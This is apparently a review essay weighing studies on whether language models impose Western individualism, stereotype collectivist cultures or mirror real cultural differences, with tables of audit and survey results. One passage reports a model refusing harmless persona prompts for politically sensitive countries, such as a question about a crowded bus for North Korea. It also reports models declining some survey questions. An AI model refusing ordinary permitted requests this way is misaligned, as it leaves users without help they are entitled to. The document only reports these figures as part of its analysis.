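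| Brazil | 4.10 | 4.27 | 4.02 |
| Russia | 4.02 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Nigeria | 4.17 | 3.77 | 3.78 |
| South Korea | 3.98 | 3.87 | 3.77 |
| Mexico | 4.05 | 3.52 | 3.50 |
| China | 3.95 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| Japan | 3.90 | 3.63 | 3.50 |
| India | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |

These figures support the first half of the view, that models impose Western individualism. Unless the user mentioned a country, the models leaned clearly towards autonomy in almost every language. But advice to Indian users scored close to 3, which the judges' instructions define as balanced, even when the only clue to the user's country was that the prompt was in Hindi. India's published gap of +0.82 arises because the faulty benchmark is even lower, at about 2.2.

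Nigeria is the cleanest test of the effect of naming a country. The audit used English as Nigeria's language, so the Nigerian prompts that named no country were the same as the American baseline. Adding "I am from Nigeria" lowered the average from 4.17 to about 3.8. The overlap with the baseline also means that a third of the answers behind Nigeria's +1.85 came from prompts that had nothing to do with Nigeria.

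The ranking of topics also holds for the judges' average scores, which can be recovered by adding the benchmark back to the published gaps. The models did give their most individualist advice about marriage, averaging about 4.3 for the wife's career, 4.2 for the arranged marriage and 3.9 for the unhappy marriage, compared with about 3.2 for the clash between religion and career and 3.1 for the dispute with the manager.

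Language had only a small effect once the prompt named the country. Compared with English, the user's own language made Claude's advice 0.14 points more collectivist, Gemini's 0.14 points more individualist, and GPT-5.4's 0.09 points more individualist. Jeripity Venkata treats these as three different mechanisms, but the evidence is too weak to support that. After the usual correction for making three comparisons, Claude's result is borderline and Gemini's is not significant, and the difference between Gemini and GPT-5.4 is tiny. The translations came from Google Translate, which may have changed the tone of emotional prompts about parents.

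The judging is another weak point. The judges' scores correlated at only 0.575, and their instructions included the user's country and the model's answer but not the dilemma, so they had to infer the user's question from the advice. Knowing the country could have influenced their scores, though it seems to have made little difference in the one case that allows a check. Answers to the same English prompts averaged 4.23 when the judges thought the user was American and 4.17 when they thought the user was Nigerian.

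A separate score for family orientation is harder to interpret. One judge, DeepSeek-V3, gave the advice an average of 2.77 for family and about 4.6 for autonomy. The audit presents 2.77 as a sign that models play down family obligation. But the judge's instructions defined 1 as strongly collectivist and 5 as strongly individualist, with no separate definition for family. If DeepSeek-V3 applied that scale to family as well, 2.77 means the advice leaned slightly towards the family.

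The wording of the dilemmas may matter even more. The person asking has nearly always taken a side already, although the audit describes the dilemmas as symmetrical. The wife does not want to give up her career, the student hates the degree and feels suffocated, and the anxious user believes they need help. An adviser who simply supports the person asking will look individualist. Some of this advice is also not distinctively Western, since recommending treatment after a year of severe anxiety is ordinary medical advice. A researcher could separate a preference for autonomy from a tendency to agree with the user by rewriting the dilemmas so that, for example, the eldest child wants to stay with the parents while friends urge the child to leave. If the models then advised staying, much of the apparent individualism would be agreement with the user.

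### Chinese models and American answers

If a model's individualism came mainly from the country where it was built, Chinese models should show less of it. Xuelin Liu and colleagues reported this pattern in an earlier study from 2024, in which GPT-3.5 and Gemini expressed individualist values while two Chinese models, ChatGLM-2 and Ernie, expressed collectivist ones. However, Haslett and colleagues point out that the study compared the models with only one group of people, 30 Chinese university students.

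Haslett and colleagues used much larger human samples and 20 models. The ten Chinese models were Baichuan2-13B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 4.5, GLM-4-Plus, Kimi 1.5, Kimi K2, Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B and Yi-34B. The ten American models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3-70B and Llama 4 Maverick.

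The models answered two surveys. In the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2.0, respondents rate how well 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity describe them. The researchers compared the models' ratings with those of 517 Chinese and 515 American participants. The second survey was a set of 19 WVS questions on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and parents beating their children can be justified. The human answers to these questions came from 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents. Each model took both surveys in English and in Chinese, with a Chinese persona, an American persona or no persona, and did so 20 times for each of the six combinations.

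To compare a model with a person, the researchers standardised each set of ratings, so that only the pattern of higher and lower ratings counted. They then calculated the cosine similarity of the two sets, which for standardised ratings is the same as an ordinary correlation. It is 1 if the patterns are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

Both American and Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Without a persona, their similarity to American respondents was higher by about 0.30 on the World Values Survey (WVS) questions and 0.18 on the moral questionnaire. These differences are large, given that average similarity across both nationalities and all conditions was only 0.43 on the WVS questions and 0.21 on the moral questionnaire. On the WVS questions, the difference was 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models than for the American ones.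 Matching the language or the persona to the respondents' nationality raised similarity by about 0.04 on the WVS questions and less than 0.02 on the moral questionnaire. The WVS comparison without personas excludes five models because they would not answer some questions, such as the one on abortion.

Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, found that the multilingual model they tested gave different moral judgments in different languages, but these differences did not preserve the moral differences between countries.

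The moral questionnaire results call for some caution, because even the average Chinese ratings were slightly more similar to individual Americans' ratings than to individual Chinese people's. Perhaps Americans agree with one another more on these statements, which would make almost any sensible set of ratings look somewhat American. This can explain only part of the result, because the lean towards Americans was much stronger in all 20 models' ratings than in the Chinese average.

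A bigger problem for the view is that a model can answer like an American without being individualist. Haslett and colleagues removed one group of questions at a time to find out which ones made the models' answers more like Americans' than Chinese participants'. On the moral questionnaire, it was the statements about care, which the models and Americans rated especially highly. Removing the statements closest to collectivism, those about loyalty and authority, made the models less similar to Chinese participants relative to Americans.

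On the WVS questions, the lean came mostly from homosexuality, casual sex, parents beating children and claiming benefits illegally, with smaller contributions from abortion and divorce. So the study is good evidence that Chinese and American models share a fairly liberal American outlook on harm and sex. It is much weaker evidence about duty to one's family, because a model can object to beating children without advising grown children to put themselves first. The 2024 result could therefore be right as well, since Chinese models could be more collectivist than American ones and still resemble Americans on most moral questions.

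### Parenting, marriage and care for the old

Other studies of family questions have mixed results. *C-VARC* (2025) presented models with 10,998 dilemmas built from Chinese social and moral rules. The models included versions of GPT, Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen and Doubao, as well as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In 65.4% of the dilemmas, at least two models made different choices. One example sets a child's preferences against the parents' authority, and the models disagreed on it. If they all simply put autonomy first, they would have agreed on a case like that.

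*A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) has an example that fits the view better. Two simulated agents, one "English-speaking" and one "African-Islamic", negotiated over how far parents should control their children's upbringing. The English-speaking agent began with all its weight on respect for personal autonomy, and the African-Islamic agent with all its weight on respect for family decisions. By the second round, the English-speaking agent still gave 0.67 to personal autonomy, while the African-Islamic agent had cut family decisions to 0.23 and moved 0.60 to a guideline about weighing cultural values and individual freedoms. This is a single worked example, but the African-Islamic agent gave up much more of its starting position, as critics would expect.

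*Purdah and Patriarchy* (2025) found that models writing open-ended texts about South Asian people tended to praise marriage and stigmatise single people, especially single women, which is nearly the opposite of individualism. In to-do lists written for speakers of Indo-Aryan languages, for example, married people had the highest bias score (0.206), often because of positive associations, and single people had the second highest (0.173), partly because of negative ones. The number of children had no consistent effect. These texts depict South Asians, whereas the ten-country audit concerns advice to them. The same model could portray Indian women as devoted to marriage and still tell an Indian woman who doubts her fiancé to follow her heart.

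The charge that models impose Western values needs a careful account of what people believe, especially about care for ageing parents, where opinion does not divide neatly between the West and the rest. According to the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank, 84% of Russian adults and 73% of French adults feel a responsibility to care for ageing parents, compared with 47% in Germany, 35% in the United Kingdom and 21% in Finland. A model that told everyone in Western Europe to put their own plans before their parents would therefore conflict with the views of most French adults.

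People in China also differ in how they understand the duty. The Chinese only children interviewed for *Caring alone*, most of whom were already looking after their parents, criticised the traditional norms of filial duty and favoured a wider range of care arrangements. In an earlier study of Chinese only children living overseas, all the respondents endorsed filial piety and saw caring for their parents as primarily their own responsibility. The researchers suggest that caregiving experience partly explains the difference. People can therefore agree almost unanimously in a survey that they have a duty and still disagree a lot about what to do next.

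Advice that puts autonomy first arguably misdescribes Westerners as well. *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, an article on medical consent, cites the philosopher Neil Levy's argument that people in the West are individualists in theory but not in practice. Western patients, too, usually make medical decisions with relatives, friends and advisers they trust. If so, a model that treats a decision about a parent's care as the user's alone may reflect Western textbooks more than the way Westerners make such decisions.

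*CultureConverse* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured the quality of models' help, which is closer to what a user with obligations might want. It tested 18 models in conversations with simulated users from ten East and Southeast Asian regions. The users disclosed their circumstances gradually, and the models had to infer the cultural constraints. GPT-5 mini gave the best help. The scores do not measure whether the help leaned towards the individual or the family.

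In one conversation, a young Singaporean Chinese woman had to hold rites at home for her mother, who had just died, while working night shifts she could not take off. Under the test's criteria, a good answer would fit a short ritual around her shifts and suggest which tasks she could delegate, while advice to skip the rites would count as a failure. The assistant drew up a one-page schedule and a list of who could do what, and the judge gave it 4 out of 5 for helpfulness. That answer is hard to place on a scale from collectivist to individualist because it let her both keep working and hold the rites.

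## The view that models reduce collectivist societies to stereotypes

Other critics object more to how models explain people than to the advice models give. They argue that a model misdescribes an Indian woman when it explains her through a textbook account of Indian culture, even if Indians put family first more often than Americans do. This objection is compatible with a Western default, because a model that treats Americans as the ordinary case can explain them by their moods and circumstances while explaining everyone else by where they come from.

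### Shame for Asia, fear and joy for Africa

Kamruzzaman and colleagues took the 7,665 events for their persona experiment from a survey of people in 16 countries and chose the 110 nationalities evenly from the United Nations' five regional groups. They gave each of the four models (Gemma2-9B, Llama3.2-3B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini) about 2.5 million prompts.

The models assigned shame more often to Asia-Pacific personas, and fear, joy and disappointment more often to African ones. They assigned more embarrassment and regret to Western personas, and more frustration and disgust to Eastern European ones. The models sometimes differed; for example, Llama assigned extra frustration to Latin American personas, while Mistral assigned it to Eastern European ones. Kamruzzaman and colleagues call the overall pattern representational harm, the harm of depicting a group reductively.

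Most of the regional differences were statistically significant, but with this many answers even trivial differences would be. One exception was shame, which Gemma attributed to African and Asia-Pacific personas at rates that did not differ significantly. The UN's Asia-Pacific group includes Saudi Arabia, Iraq, Cyprus and Tuvalu as well as China, India and Japan, so a regional figure for shame is weak evidence of how models portray any one culture.

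Some of the models also refused to answer some prompts. Llama refused 5.98% of the prompts for Asia-Pacific personas, compared with 3.82% for Eastern European, 3.81% for Western, 3.60% for African and 3.34% for Latin American and Caribbean personas. Mistral refused at most 0.02% for any region, Gemma refused seven prompts in total, and GPT-4o-mini refused none.

Llama's higher refusal rate for Asia-Pacific comes almost entirely from four countries. It refused 27% of prompts for North Korea, 15% for Saudi Arabia and 9% each for Iraq and Afghanistan. Without those four, the region's rate would be about 3.9%. For North Korea, it refused even a prompt about how someone feels on getting into a crowded bus. Switzerland and Germany are among the ten countries with the most refusals, while India and China are not. The refusals therefore seem to depend more on whether a country is politically sensitive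 than on whether it is collectivist.

### Comparing the personas with people

In a second experiment, the models had to choose from seven emotions, and Kamruzzaman and colleagues compared their choices with the emotions respondents reported in the survey, whose results date from 1994. Averaged over the four models, accuracy for joy was at least 0.85 in all 16 countries. Accuracy for shame ranged from 0.20 for Australia and the United States to 0.65 for Malawi, with China at 0.34 and India at 0.50.

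Accuracy here is only a hit rate, so the range for shame does not prove stereotyping. The Malawian personas answered "shame" for 65% of the events that Malawians had labelled as shameful. This figure does not count the times when the personas answered "shame" and the Malawians had reported guilt or anger, so a model that answered "shame" to everything would score 1.00.

The paper also gives F1 scores, which normally penalise such false alarms:

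F1 = 2 × precision × hit rate ÷ (precision + hit rate)

Precision is the share of the model's "shame" answers that were right. The published F1 for Malawi is 0.79, which matches a hit rate of 0.65 and a precision of 1. The other F1 scores also fit a precision of 1, so the calculation seems to have left out false alarms.

The models may therefore have been unusually good at identifying when Malawians feel shame, or they may have attributed shame to Malawian personas so often that they were bound to be right often. Only the second explanation would support the critics. The Malawian personas also had a hit rate of 0.78 for guilt, so they cannot have answered "shame" to everything. If the models attributed shame to Chinese personas in every situation, the hit rate for China would probably be well above 0.34, which is lower than the rates for Austria (0.49) and Spain (0.42).

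Kamruzzaman and colleagues then added a gender to each persona. They report that this improved accuracy mainly where it matched a stereotype, such as anger in men and fear in women. These figures are hard to accept because, for fear, adding "male" lowers the hit rate by exactly 0.01 and adding "female" raises it by exactly 0.05 in all 16 countries. Real measurements of different people's experiences would not change by the same amount in every country. The results for nationality alone do not have this problem, and the averages I have quoted agree with the separate figures for each model.

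### Three explanations of one quarrel

In the main experiment, the models were instructed not to explain their answers. The rationales come from a separate, smaller run covering 20 countries, so they do not explain the regional counts of shame. Llama's three rationales about the quarrel over a new house are the clearest examples of what the critics dislike.

The Chinese spouse's rationale opens with harmony and respect for elders, although no elder appears in the event. Its next point is that the quarrel implies the two cannot settle their differences together, which could disappoint a couple anywhere. It ends with the claim that this failure goes against "the Confucian values of familial unity and cooperation".

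The Indian rationale begins with the claim that heated discussions are common in India because of cultural and family expectations around marriage and home life. It then lists decor, location and budget as things the couple might disagree about, but doesn't mention any relatives. It ends by attributing frustration at a spouse who raises their voice to the paramount importance of keeping the peace in Indian culture. Culture is thus used to explain both why Indian couples quarrel and why quarrelling upsets them, and such a flexible explanation would have fitted almost any answer. Kamruzzaman and colleagues object mainly to the first sentence, which makes conflict seem normal or even inevitable in Indian homes.

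The American spouse worries that the conversation might escalate or damage the relationship, and is uneasy about the uncertain outcome. The rationale doesn't mention any culture. Kamruzzaman and colleagues classify it under individual concerns, but it contains nothing about rights, freedom or personal choice. If a Chinese persona had expressed the same worry in the same words, a reader could easily have taken it as a sign of how much Chinese people value harmony.

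All three spouses care about getting on with their partner, but the model attributes this to culture only for the Chinese and Indian spouses. The persona prompts may have encouraged cultural answers, since one of them requires "strict accordance with the nature of this identity". But the American persona came with the same instructions, so they cannot explain the difference.

### Culture for some people, psychology for others

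Kamruzzaman and colleagues print 24 more rationales. Three rationales, including the one about the house quarrel, concern Americans, and none of them mentions American culture. Of the three about Chinese people, two refer to a Chinese upbringing or Confucian values, and the third predicts shame at an employer's sexual advance because it would dishonour the family.

However, the personas from Norway, Sweden and Germany also appeal to their country's values or to growing up there. The German one says that Germans value family. But a Zambian who has not finished their homework is simply worried about trouble with the teachers, and an Indian is proud of having studied psychology against the wishes of relatives. In these examples the main difference is between the United States and nearly every other country, rather than between individualist and collectivist countries.

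The topic lists show a similar pattern. The word "culture" appears in the largest topics for China, India, Malawi, Russia and Cuba, but in none of those for the United States. Neither the lists nor the examples show how often the rationales invoked culture or relied on a stereotype. Kamruzzaman and colleagues read a subset of the rationales by hand but do not report what share did either.

Linguists call this kind of asymmetry markedness. A category is marked if speakers signal it explicitly and unmarked if it serves as the default, as *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) explains. Earlier studies found markedness in models' descriptions of people and customs. In *Marked Personas* (2023), the words that distinguished generated portraits of several non-white groups from those of white people included "culture", "traditional", "proud" and "heritage",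 while GPT-3.5 described white people in everyday words such as "good". *CULTURE-GEN* (2024) tested GPT-4, Llama 2-13B and Mistral-7B on topics such as food, music and clothing. According to *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026), these models used "traditional" far more often for non-Western cultures than for Western ones.

*InsideOut* (Wan, Chen and Chang, 2025) is the best source for a rate. Wan and colleagues had five models write interviews between a reporter and local people in ten countries. Another model, o4-mini, chosen for its agreement with two human annotators, judged whether the reporter sounded like an insider or an outsider. The table gives the percentage of scripts in which the reporter sounded like an outsider, for four of the countries.

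| Model | United States | India | China | Papua New Guinea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 50.9 | 42.2 | 72.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.7 | 39.5 | 48.9 | 94.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.7 | 20.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.2 | 18.9 | 44.8 | 86.6 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 21.0 | 47.7 | 51.6 | 79.2 |

Every model treated the United States as the most familiar country. In Wan and colleagues' examples, the reporter asks Americans about their choices and reflections, and asks people in China and Pakistan about tradition and its conflict with modern life. But the figures for India vary so much that it is hard to identify a single pattern in how the models treat collectivist societies.

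Models that write about culture produce American clichés as well as Chinese ones. The words most distinctive of the Chinese scripts included "filial", "piety", "Confucianism" and "lantern", while the American list included "individualism", "inclusion" and "jazz". Because the method selects words that set one country apart, it would find clichés even in scripts that were mostly about something else.

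Wan and colleagues tried to close the gap between countries. Giving GPT-4o extra information from Wikipedia or Reddit did not help. Having it criticise and rewrite its scripts narrowed the gap, but by making the reporter treat Americans as foreigners too. On a smaller set of prompts, the most elaborate version of this method raised the share of outsider scripts from 41% to 89% for India and from zero to 80% for the United States.

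Shahid (2026), in *Computational Orientalism*, examined explanations of political events and used the term "intelligibility asymmetry" for differences such as a model attributing a Middle Eastern conflict to sectarian tensions or tribal loyalties but a Western one to governance failure or partisan polarisation. On a scale from 0 to 3, GPT-4 averaged 1.89 and Falcon3-7B, a small model built in Abu Dhabi, averaged 2.26. Shahid also found that GPT-4 acknowledged the region's diversity and then generalised about it in 123 of 140 conversations. If that is right, such an acknowledgement is poor evidence that a model has avoided stereotyping.

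These scores are weaker evidence than they appear. Claude Sonnet 4.5 assigned all of them, and no independent human coders checked its reliability. Only a quarter of the opening questions compared the Middle East with the West, and it is unclear how a scorer can find unequal treatment in a conversation about only one region. Some questions asked about "Middle Eastern" societies in general, which made it hard for a model to answer without generalising.

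### Individualism and collectivism as opposites

A textbook contrast can also distort by making individualist and collectivist values seem to compete. In an early experiment, reported in *I Am Not Them*, Dong, Zhunis and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 2-70B to rate their agreement with eight individualist and nine collectivist statements from 1 to 9. They ran the experiment in English, German, French, Chinese, Korean and Japanese. Without a persona, GPT-3.5 agreed with both kinds of statement. In English, it averaged 7.00 for individualism and 7.37 for collectivism.

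The researchers then told the models to answer as a person who attached extreme importance to either individualism or collectivism. In English, an individualist persona raised GPT-3.5's agreement with individualism to 8.49 and cut its agreement with collectivism to 3.41. In Chinese, a collectivist persona raised its agreement with collectivism from 7.54 to 8.57 and cut its agreement with individualism from 7.66 to 4.15. On average across the six languages, GPT-3.5's agreement with the opposing values fell 3.45 times as much as its agreement with the persona's own values rose. The ratio was 5.18 for Gemini Pro and 1.84 for Llama 2. Dong and colleagues compare this to human prejudice against outsiders.

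Much of the imbalance comes from the scale, because a model that starts at 7 can rise by only two points but can fall by six. In English, GPT-3.5 covered about 75% of the available distance upwards and 62% downwards. By that measure, it moved further towards the persona's own values than away from the other side's in four of the six languages, all except French and Korean.

The fall is still informative because GPT-3.5 inferred much of the hostility to cooperation and relatives. The individualist persona was described as giving priority to themselves and their immediate family, but not as disliking cooperation or caring little for relatives. People can value both independence and family, and GPT-3.5 had endorsed both before it received a persona. When the researchers removed the label "Individualism" or "Collectivism" and left only the description, the fall was smaller but still averaged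 2.52 points.

Agreement with collectivist values fell more than agreement with individualist ones, but this is not clear evidence of a bias against collectivism. Dong and colleagues used individualist personas only in the three European languages and collectivist personas only in the three Asian ones, so the language may have caused the difference. They also assigned each persona an outlook rather than a nationality, and a model could portray the two outlooks as opposed without portraying every Chinese person as a collectivist.

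### When the generalisation is true

The claim that family matters more in India may be true, and if so, a model that left it out would be less informative and no fairer to Indians. The social-norms study by Liu and colleagues shows why the claim's accuracy would still not answer the critics.

The raters who found GPT-4o's rules less stereotypical than the human ones also found them about as accurate, except for China, where they scored 0.2 points lower on the five-point scale. Liu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's rules may be less stereotypical because people feel freer to stereotype their own group, or because GPT-4o has too little information about a culture to repeat stereotypes about it.

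Raters judged several rules about family to be both accurate and stereotypical. All five Indian raters gave the highest accuracy score to the rule that it is traditional to have an arranged marriage, and all five called it a stereotype. Four of the five raters for China gave the highest accuracy score to the rule that it is honourable to fulfil family obligations, and all five called it a stereotype. But their scores for how specific this rule was to China ranged from 1 to 4 out of 5, so some of them evidently thought that people in many other countries honour family obligations too.

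This is the critics' best evidence that a true statement can mislead. An answer that mentions family duty only for Chinese people implies that it is peculiar to them, even if every sentence is correct. However, the evidence comes from a small and unusual group. Only seven people rated the Indian rules and 14 the Chinese ones, and all of them lived in the United States or Canada. Before rating, they answered questions about pictures of flags, landmarks and festivals, which the researchers used to bring their cultural identity to mind. This may have made them notice stereotypes more readily than they otherwise would.

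When GPT-4o rated rules on behalf of a nationality, it also seemed to understate how much people of that nationality disagree. It predicted that most Iranians would strongly agree that their society does not encourage young bachelors to live alone, and that Americans would strongly disagree, but the Iranian raters were divided.

The reply defends only the comparison that family matters more in India than in the United States. The Llama rationale also contains a generalisation about how couples behave, that heated discussions are common in Indian homes, and an explanation, that this is "due to" cultural and family expectations. Even conclusive evidence that Indians value family more than Americans do would not show that Indian couples argue more, or that culture is the reason.

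The reply therefore works against anyone who calls every mention of Indian families a stereotype, but it does not justify the rationales that Kamruzzaman and colleagues quote. A defender could still say that a persona prompt gives a model only a nationality, so the model can do no better than guess based on the group.

Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) provide newer evidence on such guesses in *Alignment by Stereotyping*, though about values rather than emotions. They gave seven models profiles of 1,000 World Values Survey respondents, which listed traits such as age, education, occupation and continent but not country. The models were GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3, QwQ-32B, Llama-3.1 (8B and 70B) and Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B). They asked each model to answer 55 survey questions as the respondent would.

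For five of the seven models, the profile made the answers more like the person's own. For GPT-5.1, the average correlation rose from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 81% of people, GPT-5.1's answers were also closer to the middle of the person's demographic group than the person's real answers were. When the researchers used another group member's answers instead of the model's, those answers were closer to the middle than the person's about half the time. Five of the seven models also exaggerated the differences between groups of respondents.

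Zhong and colleagues call this stereotyping, but comparing the model with another person is a harsh test. Even a good statistician who knew only a stranger's age, schooling and continent would fail it, because guessing near the middle of the group minimizes error. The result is more worrying if a model keeps guessing this way after it has learned more about the person.

The researchers tested that by replacing the profile with a simulated conversation in which the user asked for advice about careers or investments. The share of people whom GPT-5.1 pulled towards their group fell from 81% to 32%. But its answers did not become more like the users' own. The correlation was 0.539 after the conversations about careers and 0.574 after those about investments, both lower than when GPT-5.1 knew nothing about the user. Conversations about money and jobs may reveal little about someone's values, and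 Zhong and colleagues did not test conversations about family.

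## The view that models reproduce real cultural differences

If people in China write about their relatives more than people in the United States do, a model that predicts Chinese text well has to mention relatives more often in Chinese, and it doesn't need to be taught a theory of collectivism to do so. On this view, a difference between a model's answers for two countries is information about those countries, and removing it would make the model worse.

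The most direct evidence comes from *Cultural tendencies in generative AI* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), in which Lu, Song and Zhang gave two models the same psychological tests in English and in Chinese.

### The same questions in two languages

The models were GPT-4 (version gpt-4-1106-preview) and ERNIE 3.5, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. Each took every test 100 times in each language, according to Dolan's *A simple language switch can make AI models behave significantly differently* (2026).

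Four of the tests measured social orientation, or how far someone puts shared goals and norms before their own. In three, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group", an example from MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn't culturally neutral, research finds*. In the fourth, they chose between pairs of circles, where more overlap meant a closer tie to family, friends or colleagues. When tested in Chinese, both models agreed more with the collectivist statements and chose circles with more overlap.

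The other three tests measured cognitive style. Psychologists call a style analytic if it relies on formal logic and explains behaviour by personal traits, and holistic if it attends more to context. In the first test, the models attributed someone's behaviour to personality or situation. In the second, they assessed a valid argument with an absurd conclusion: everything made of plants is healthy, cigarettes are made of plants, so cigarettes are healthy. In the third, they estimated how likely various changes were, such as two fighting kindergartners becoming lovers as adults. In Chinese, the models gave more weight to the situation, rejected the cigarette argument more often and rated change as more likely. Cultural psychologists report the same tendencies in East Asians.

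These answers are harder to dismiss as stereotypes than those of a Chinese persona, because the prompts did not ask for a persona. A cliché about dutiful sons also would not help a model answer a question about cigarettes. The psychological literature would, however, and Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, point out that many of the test items are public and were probably in the training text. The test about personality and situation was the exception, so its result is the best evidence that the models were not just recalling known items, though they could still have learned the general finding from a textbook.

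Lu and colleagues also asked GPT to choose an advertising slogan for an insurance company. In English, it favoured "Your future, your peace of mind. Our insurance." In Chinese, it leaned towards "Your family's future, your promise. Our insurance." This advice is useful if the second slogan sells more insurance in China, but the researchers compared GPT's choices only with each other, not with customers' preferences.

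In a last experiment, English prompts told the models to answer as an average person born and living in China. The answers moved close to those the models had given in Chinese. Defenders can take this as a sign that the models have the information whatever the prompt's language. But it also weakens the argument that the Chinese answers cannot be stereotypes, since persona prompts are the standard way to elicit stereotypes, and this one produced much the same answers.

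Language is also an imperfect guide to culture. Zhang notes in MIT Sloan's *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025) that many people in Singapore and Malaysia use English, while most English training text comes from individualist countries. A Singaporean who writes in English may therefore get the same answer as an American.

### Whether newer models do the same

Sun and Wang tried to repeat the study with eight newer models, four American (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and four Chinese (Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and ERNIE 4.5). They used 30 to 60 items per experiment, while most of the original tests had 4 to 12. Overall, the language of the prompt made almost no difference. A few models shifted on particular tasks, but not consistently. On the test about personality and situation, for example, Qwen's ratings were 0.57 points higher in Chinese and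 ERNIE's were 0.18 points lower.

The failure to replicate is weaker evidence against the original finding than it looks. Lu and colleagues had not released their prompts, so Sun and Wang wrote new ones, some of which could have suppressed the effect. In the test about personality and situation, they told the models to respond as an "average Chinese person" in both languages. In the original study, a nearly identical instruction had made the English answers resemble the Chinese ones. Sun and Wang's sample prompt also includes an instruction not to make assumptions about cultural background.

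Still, other research gives little reason to expect a reliable effect of language. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, found no stable switching between Chinese and English in GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that switching between the two languages significantly changed scores on two of Hofstede's dimensions for GPT and two for DeepSeek, but did not significantly change either model's individualism score. *Somatic in the East, Psychological in the West?* (2025) compared how Llama, GPT, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek models express symptoms of depression with human patterns. Using the local language improved the match in only half of the 30 settings.

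### What a "medium to large" effect means

Zhang and Lu told Dolan that their effects were "medium to large by behavioral science standards". Such labels usually refer to Cohen's d:

d = difference between two averages ÷ standard deviation of the answers

By convention, a d of 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For people, the standard deviation reflects how much individuals differ, but for a model it reflects only how much its repeated answers vary. Sun and Wang list the original study's temperature as 0, at which a model nearly always picks the most likely next word. Its answers then vary little, so even a small difference can produce a large d.

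In *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2023) provide the human data needed to see how much this matters. They had GPT-4 fill in a ten-item personality questionnaire 1,000 times in English as an American and 1,000 times in Korean as a South Korean. Scores for each trait run from 2 to 14. The table shows how far the South Korean averages fell below the American ones.

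| Trait | Gap in points, people | Gap in points, GPT-4 | d, people | d, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 0.34 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 1.10 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.59 |

GPT-4 understated four of the five gaps when they were measured in points, but overstated four of the five when they were measured in standard deviations, because its answers varied only 28% to 58% as much as people's. A medium or large d for GPT-4 and ERNIE therefore does not show whether the gap between their English and Chinese answers is bigger or smaller than the gap between Americans and Chinese people.

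GPT-4 got the direction of the difference right for all five traits, which Niszczota and colleagues take as preliminary evidence that models can mimic cultural differences. But the South Koreans scored lower than the Americans on every trait, so a tendency to give lower scores in Korean would be enough to produce this result. GPT-4 seems to have had this tendency for some traits. When it answered as an American, its conscientiousness score was 12.57 in English and 11.71 in Korean. Changing the persona to a South Korean lowered the Korean score by only another 0.14. For agreeableness, the South Korean persona scored slightly higher than the American one when both used the Korean questionnaire.

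### Self-descriptions from 73 countries

A model is less likely to match real cultural differences by chance when it is tested on many countries. In *On the Cultural Sensitivity of Large Language Models*, Luo, Du and Qiu (2024) told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to imagine being someone from each of 73 countries and regions and to write ten statements beginning "I am". They repeated this 12 times per country with GPT-3.5 and five times with GPT-4. They then used GPT-4 to count the statements that mentioned social roles, relationships or group membership.

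The models wrote fewer social statements for more individualist countries, with a correlation of −0.35 for GPT-3.5 and −0.37 for GPT-4. However, the only human comparison was Hofstede's individualism index. The researchers did not collect self-descriptions from people in the 73 countries, and relied on earlier studies that had found the pattern in a few places, including the United States, Japan, Kenya, China and India.

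At a correlation of −0.37, the index accounts for about 14% of the variation between countries. Some familiar contrasts are missing. Social statements made up 36% of GPT-4's output for the United States, 35% for India and 25% for Japan. The highest share, 59%, was for Lithuania, which the index places on the individualist side.

Luo and colleagues report a stronger correlation of −0.52 when people did the counting. But the human ratings they list for each country correlate with the index at only about −0.07, so either the −0.52 or the list must be wrong.

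The method of counting is also a problem. A Swiss persona's love of yodelling counted as social because it expressed national heritage. *Marked Personas* and *CULTURE-GEN* found that models mention heritage and tradition more for some groups than for others. If models do this more for less individualist countries, they could produce the whole correlation even if they had no information about how people there describe themselves.

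### The argument from matching direction

Luo and colleagues conclude that GPT has probably developed "a deep and generalized representation" of how individualism relates to people's idea of themselves. Their reasoning, which other defenders of the models share, has three steps:

1. People in collectivist countries differ from people in individualist countries in a certain direction.
2. The model's answers for those countries differ in the same direction.
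3. Therefore the model represents the cultures.

There is good evidence for some of these cultural differences. *Culture and Attention* describes a substantial number of studies in which East Asians were more sensitive to context than North Americans. But national averages hide differences within countries. *Historical Sustenance Style and Social Orientations in China* reports that Mongolian Chinese people were more independent than Han Chinese people and less likely to give their babies common names. It also notes that collectivist tendencies within the United States are strongest in the Deep South. A model could reproduce the average difference between China and the United States and still be wrong about a Mongolian Chinese family or a family in Mississippi.

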